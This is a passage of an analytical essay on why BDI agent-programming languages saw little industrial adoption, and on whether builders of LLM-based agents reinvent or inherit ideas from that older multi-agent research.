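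Agent researchers nominated many of the applications in the sample, so it leans towards systems those researchers had heard of. Some developers didn't name their platform, so the true share of BDI systems may be higher than 10%. 82% of the applications were mainly about coordinating several agents and only 9% about making individual agents intelligent, but Müller and Fischer had asked for multi-agent systems.

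Three different methods led to much the same conclusion, that agents had real uses, mostly in logistics and manufacturing, telecoms, aerospace and e-commerce, but that few of those systems used the BDI languages. Nobody could have drawn a random sample, because no list of all agent systems existed.

The surveys are weaker evidence of a decline, since each describes a single period. The best evidence comes from participants such as Dignum and Dignum, who had attended most AAMAS conferences since 2002. In *Agents are Dead. Long live Agents!* (2020), they reported falling activity on agent languages, design methods and development frameworks, and wrote that research on agent communication languages had "totally disappeared".

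### Whether the languages were worth learning

One company did report a large benefit, writing in 2006 that BDI technology could raise developers' productivity by an average of 350% across a range of complex business applications, and by over 500% for Java coding alone. Taken literally, the first figure means that a nine-week job would take two weeks. But the company was writing about its own product, and Winikoff, who quotes the claim with some scepticism, knew of no later study that had tested it. If the gain had been that large and easy to reproduce, rival companies would probably have copied it, and the surveys show little sign that they did.

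Programmers had to learn to think in terms of triggers, context conditions and intentions before agent languages could save them any time, and Logan argued that this learning could take more time than the languages saved. He thought the effort was not worthwhile because the languages helped with the easy part of the job.

Nearly all BDI languages of the mid-2010s handled basic plan selection and offered some help when a plan failed. They gave little help with harder decisions, such as which of several suitable plans to adopt, which intention to work on next, what to do when two intentions interfere, or when to give up on a goal.

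Logan's example is a taxi agent that accepts a fare in the centre of town but not one in the suburbs, because it expects more passengers in the centre later. A typical BDI language couldn't express that choice directly, because its agents took on every goal for which they had a suitable plan. The taxi agent would accept both fares. By default it would then alternate between the two intentions, one step at a time, which could mean driving a little way towards one passenger and then a little way towards the other. A programmer could prevent this, but in Jason, customising how an agent chose between intentions meant writing Java, and someone who had to write the hardest part in Java might as well write the rest in it too.

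PRS remained a niche system even though its metalevel plans let programmers control an agent's intentions in the same language as its other plans. That may count against Logan's argument, but PRS programmers still had to write these decisions themselves, whereas Logan wanted the language to handle more of them automatically. Researchers had built parts of this, including methods for detecting conflicts between intentions and scheduling around them, but the popular platforms hadn't adopted them. So no one knows whether a language with all these features would have attracted outside programmers.

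Logan does have a good answer to the excuse that adoption was low because new languages always take time. Object-oriented languages took nearly twenty years to become mainstream, but they spread because programmers had a new kind of job, such as building graphical interfaces, that was difficult in older languages like C. The equivalent jobs for agent languages were controlling robots and simple autonomous vehicles, and companies were already doing those jobs without agent languages.

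### More languages, or better ones

Winikoff, who had helped create Prometheus, told his colleagues in 2012 to stop designing agent languages and methodologies. He called this his most controversial recommendation. The applications he examined mainly involved coordination. One used game theory to schedule coast guard patrols, and others dealt with saving energy or managing an electricity grid. None of them needed an agent with beliefs and intentions. He wanted researchers to work on how agents interact and on how to gain confidence that a system will behave reasonably, since companies needed both.

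Logan replied that this advice risked becoming a self-fulfilling prophecy. Perhaps developers built coordination systems because the agent languages were no good for building intelligent agents, in which case abandoning the languages would ensure that nobody ever used them. The surveys can't settle this, because a project that switched from a BDI language to C++ wouldn't show up as a BDI application. The robots and vehicles are better evidence, and they support Logan because they show that people did want programs that pursue goals in a changing world.

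Winikoff's own account also makes it hard to blame immature tools for low adoption. In the early 2000s, he recalled, even advanced students found BDI agents difficult to build. There were no textbooks, the methodologies were unfinished and the software was unreliable or unsupported. By 2012 the field had textbooks, mature methodologies and solid tools, but adoption had not risen to match. Logan similarly points out that programmers switched from C to C++, even though the early C++ development tools were worse, because C++ made some applications easier to write.

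Dignum and Dignum nevertheless argued in 2020 that one of the two main causes of failure was the lack of a platform that anyone outside the field could use. This can be consistent with Winikoff's view, since a tool can be mature for people who already think in BDI terms but useless to everyone else. Dignum and Dignum compared agent platforms with deep learning, where people could download a package and quickly start on their own problems. They also thought BDI suited only certain kinds of problem. Many real tasks are easier to write as ordinary step-by-step procedures, and forcing them into goals and plans made the programs convoluted.

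The other cause they gave was that the platforms left out essential features of the problems. Video game characters looked like an ideal use for agents because they should have goals and behave consistently over time. A BDI program could decide that a guard should search a room, but the platforms gave no support for steering the guard's body through it. The literature also didn't explain how to connect the slower reasoning about tactics to the fast control of movement. A game studio that had to solve these problems itself gained little from using a platform.

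### When ordinary software could do the same job

Meanwhile, mainstream programming was acquiring some of the same features. In reactive programming, a developer treats incoming events as a stream and writes standing queries over it, such as "tell me when pressure falls while this valve is open". Such a query serves much the same purpose as the trigger and context condition of a BDI plan. Logan noted that these systems could answer simple queries within microseconds, even over very large collections of data. BDI's ability to try another plan after a failure was harder to reproduce, but still possible. By 2013 reactive programming was part of the model curriculum for computer science degrees, so students could learn it without hearing of BDI.

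Planning programs had also become faster. By 2012 the best ones could solve over half the problems from an international planning competition in under a tenth of a second. That weakened the case for storing ready-made plans.

Logan presented these developments as a threat to a niche that was already small, so they better explain why the agent languages never recovered than why they had failed to spread. Mainstream programmers also did not necessarily take the ideas from agent research. Winikoff complained that researchers in service-oriented computing, who build large systems out of separate web services, tended to reinvent what the agent field already had.

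### Knowledge that someone had to write

Another problem with all the older platforms was that an agent had only the knowledge somebody had written into it. For the travel agent of 1999, that meant a vocabulary of journeys and fares, a directory of services, and a converter for each old database. Nwana and Ndumu wrote that even the car industry would struggle to agree on a standard vocabulary for something as simple as cars.

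Having to write plans by hand helps explain why agents so rarely did anything that would have justified learning a new language. An agent with twenty plans behaves much like an ordinary program with twenty well-chosen rules. The advantages of BDI grow with the size of the plan library, but so does the work of writing it. This work can't by itself explain why programmers preferred Java, since they wrote everything by hand there too.

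It may also explain where BDI agents succeeded. The shuttle's fault procedures were already in the astronauts' manuals, and the air-combat simulator drew on the tactics of trained pilots. Logan names military simulations as one of the few niches where the benefits outweighed the costs. In such cases, someone had already worked out the procedures and written them down, so the agent's programmers mostly had to translate them.

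Logan's explanation, which weighs the platforms' benefits against their drawbacks, is the most convincing of these. A major drawback was that developers had to write the agents' knowledge by hand. The explanation accounts for why the platforms were adopted only in niches and why better tools and textbooks made little difference. The evidence for it is indirect, though, because none of the surveys included a question about why companies had turned the platforms down.

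### The charge of reinvention

When LLM agents became popular in 2023, few of their builders used the older field's vocabulary. Like Bădică and colleagues, Botti (2025) objected in *Agentic AI and Multiagentic* that "agentic AI" is mostly a new name for an old subject. One of his examples is IBM's illustration of agentic AI, a smart home in which one system coordinates separate agents for the thermostat, lights and appliances to save energy. Researchers in distributed AI had studied such systems for decades.

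Botti worried that someone who searches only for "agentic AI" won't find the earlier work on negotiation, trust or coordination. He also pointed to the dozens of new frameworks for LLM agents, many of which solve the same problems separately and can't easily work together. Agent researchers faced the same fragmentation in the 1990s and set up FIPA to deal with it.

He is right about the terminology, but a shared concept doesn't prove that the older solution would have helped. A developer who sets up a planner with several workers is using an arrangement that agent researchers know well, but can do so in an afternoon, perhaps without any theory. Showing that reinvention was wasteful would require cases where builders lost time or caused harm because they didn't know about an existing result. The mistakes that Wooldridge and Jennings listed in 1998, such as using too many agents, are more likely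 to supply such cases than the general idea of an agent.

Agent researchers in the 1990s were also accused of ignoring their predecessors. Nwana and Ndumu complained of "much re-invention of wheels" and of old ideas under new labels, when the field could have drawn on excellent work from the late 1970s and 1980s. They had built ZEUS by openly borrowing from that literature and adding a few new parts. So LLM builders aren't the first to ignore earlier work, and doing so didn't stop the agent field from producing useful work.

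Dignum and Dignum made a more practical argument in 2025, recommending that builders start with a traditional agent and use a language model for specific parts. The agent should keep track of the goal and check that each result is as expected, while the model works out the practical details of a complex action. One of their examples shows that a good result from a model doesn't guarantee another. A model books flights to a conference and sensibly chooses a return after the last session. When asked to book flights to another conference, it chooses a return on the last morning because that flight is on sale.

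Dignum and Dignum thought that a wrong action is in some ways worse than none. If an agent can't find a suitable action, it asks the user, who can fix the problem at once. If it books the wrong flight, other agents may book a hotel and a taxi to match, and someone has to find and undo all of it. They also noted that running costs are negligible for a traditional agent but can reach a few hundred dollars a month for one that keeps calling a commercial model.

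They also took some of the blame, writing that their own community had "failed to communicate and leverage their own work". This is fairer than saying that LLM builders didn't bother to read. A developer in 2023 who wanted to use the older research would have found a large literature full of formal logic, along with platforms that few people outside the field had ever used.

Their paper understates how much LLM systems had taken up from the older field. A table comparing that field's concepts with current practice lists negotiation, trust and voting as absent or unused, but LLM agents were already using voting, at least.

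### Whether the older field was solving a different problem

LLM builders inherited little, probably because what they needed most did not yet exist. Nwana and Ndumu listed requests that a really useful information agent should be able to handle. One was to pick out messages from Bob, summarise them, and present the summary when the user had a 15-minute gap. Another was to compile a report on the latest financial results of a company's six main competitors, spending no more than £400 on access fees. They wrote that virtually no system of the time could handle such requests.

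An LLM agent with access to a mailbox, a calendar and the web can now attempt both. It doesn't need a formal vocabulary of finance to read an annual report, and nobody has to write a separate program to extract the figures from each company's website. These requirements were among the main obstacles in 1999. Large-scale training on text, rather than agent languages or methodologies, removed them. Botti accepts this, and calls a language model's ability to interpret an arbitrary instruction and break it into steps a leap beyond a BDI agent with a fixed library of plans.

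The typical failure has changed as well. Developers of BDI agents spent their time writing more plans, because an agent without a suitable plan did nothing. A language model almost always produces some action, so builders of LLM agents spend much of their time preventing wrong actions. Much of the older work on plan libraries and shared vocabularies is little help in preventing them.

But this argument covers only the problems caused by a lack of knowledge. An assistant has to decide whether to interrupt its user no matter how it learned what a meeting is. Two agents that write to the same file can overwrite each other's work, whether a programmer or a model chose their actions. For problems like these, the older researchers had experiments and working designs that LLM builders could have used.

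### Looking for evidence of inheritance

The dispute over reinvention is partly a question of fact, and Fan and Lan have made the most systematic attempt to answer it. They compared ten older families of agent design, including BDI, with eight general runtimes for LLM agents and 42 systems or studies that each focus on a particular mechanism. They stopped collecting material on 26 July 2026.

They gave each match between an old mechanism and a new one two separate codes. The first describes how the two are related:

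| Code | Relation |
|---|---|
| E1 | The new system's developers name the older design as a source |
| E2 | The new system has a similar structure and similar control, without that acknowledgement |
| E3 | It solves the same control problem in a different way |
| E4 | The structures look alike, but nothing suggests that one came from the other |

The second code, from D0 to D4, describes how deeply the new system implements the mechanism. For an intention, D0 means the system only uses the word or a similar idea, and D1 means it has a function that developers can call for a comparable purpose. At D2 it stores the intention as a record. At D3 a specific event, such as a failed step, makes the runtime act on that record, for instance by dropping the intention. At D4 the system also changes how it makes that decision based on past results.

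The codes are separate because a paper can cite BDI but borrow little more than its vocabulary, or rebuild most of the mechanism without mentioning BDI.

Fan and Lan rated BDI at D3 in all three of its matches. Systems that combine a language model with explicit beliefs, goals and plans received E1 because their developers say where the design came from. Cognitive Control Architecture, which keeps a graph of what the agent is meant to do and calls an adjudicator when the agent's actions depart from it, received E2. Devil's Advocate, in which a model reflects on its plan before and after acting and can backtrack, received E3. Fan and Lan found no D4 system, meaning one that learns from experience when to keep or drop an intention.

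Fan and Lan's detailed list contains 19 matches across the ten families. Only the BDI hybrids are coded E1, while thirteen of the other matches are coded E3. From this pattern, Fan and Lan conclude that developers often arrived at such mechanisms independently.

This supports Botti's view that builders are repeating earlier work, but a missing acknowledgement doesn't prove there was no influence. The standard AI textbook, by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, presents AI as the study of intelligent agents, so many engineers will have learned the basic ideas as students and would see no reason to cite them. Fan and Lan also used "BDI intention" as a search term, which made systems that acknowledge BDI easier to find. They picked the systems that implemented each mechanism most deeply, so we can't tell from the 19 matches what is typical of commercial products.

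The codes are also one person's provisional judgements, and they don't measure performance. We won't know whether an LLM agent with a full BDI commitment strategy does any better than one with a simple to-do list until someone compares them.

Their explanation of why the new systems only partly reproduce the old mechanisms is useful whoever is right about inheritance. In the older designs, one architecture specified how memory, goals and failures affected each other. In LLM systems, different teams often build these parts as separate components, and a component that detects a failure may lack permission to change the goal. The records are also less stable. The program defined the format of a BDI intention, but an LLM may interpret a plan stored as a paragraph of text differently each time it reads it.

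### Bringing the work to LLM builders

Agent researchers have begun to address LLM builders directly. In 2020 Dignum and Dignum presented their criticism of the field at AAMAS, the field's own conference. They wrote their 2025 paper for a programme on collaboration between LLM-based agents at a much broader meeting, the 2026 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. Bădică and colleagues' 2025 survey and Winikoff's 2025 talk also explain the older concepts alongside LLM systems.

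These are still mostly papers and talks by academics, and they may not reach an engineer who learns from product documentation and example code. Dignum and Dignum's comparison with deep learning suggests that software people can download and use straight away would be more effective. For commitment strategies, that might be a small add-on for a popular LLM framework, which an engineer could try on a real task in an afternoon without having read anything about BDI.
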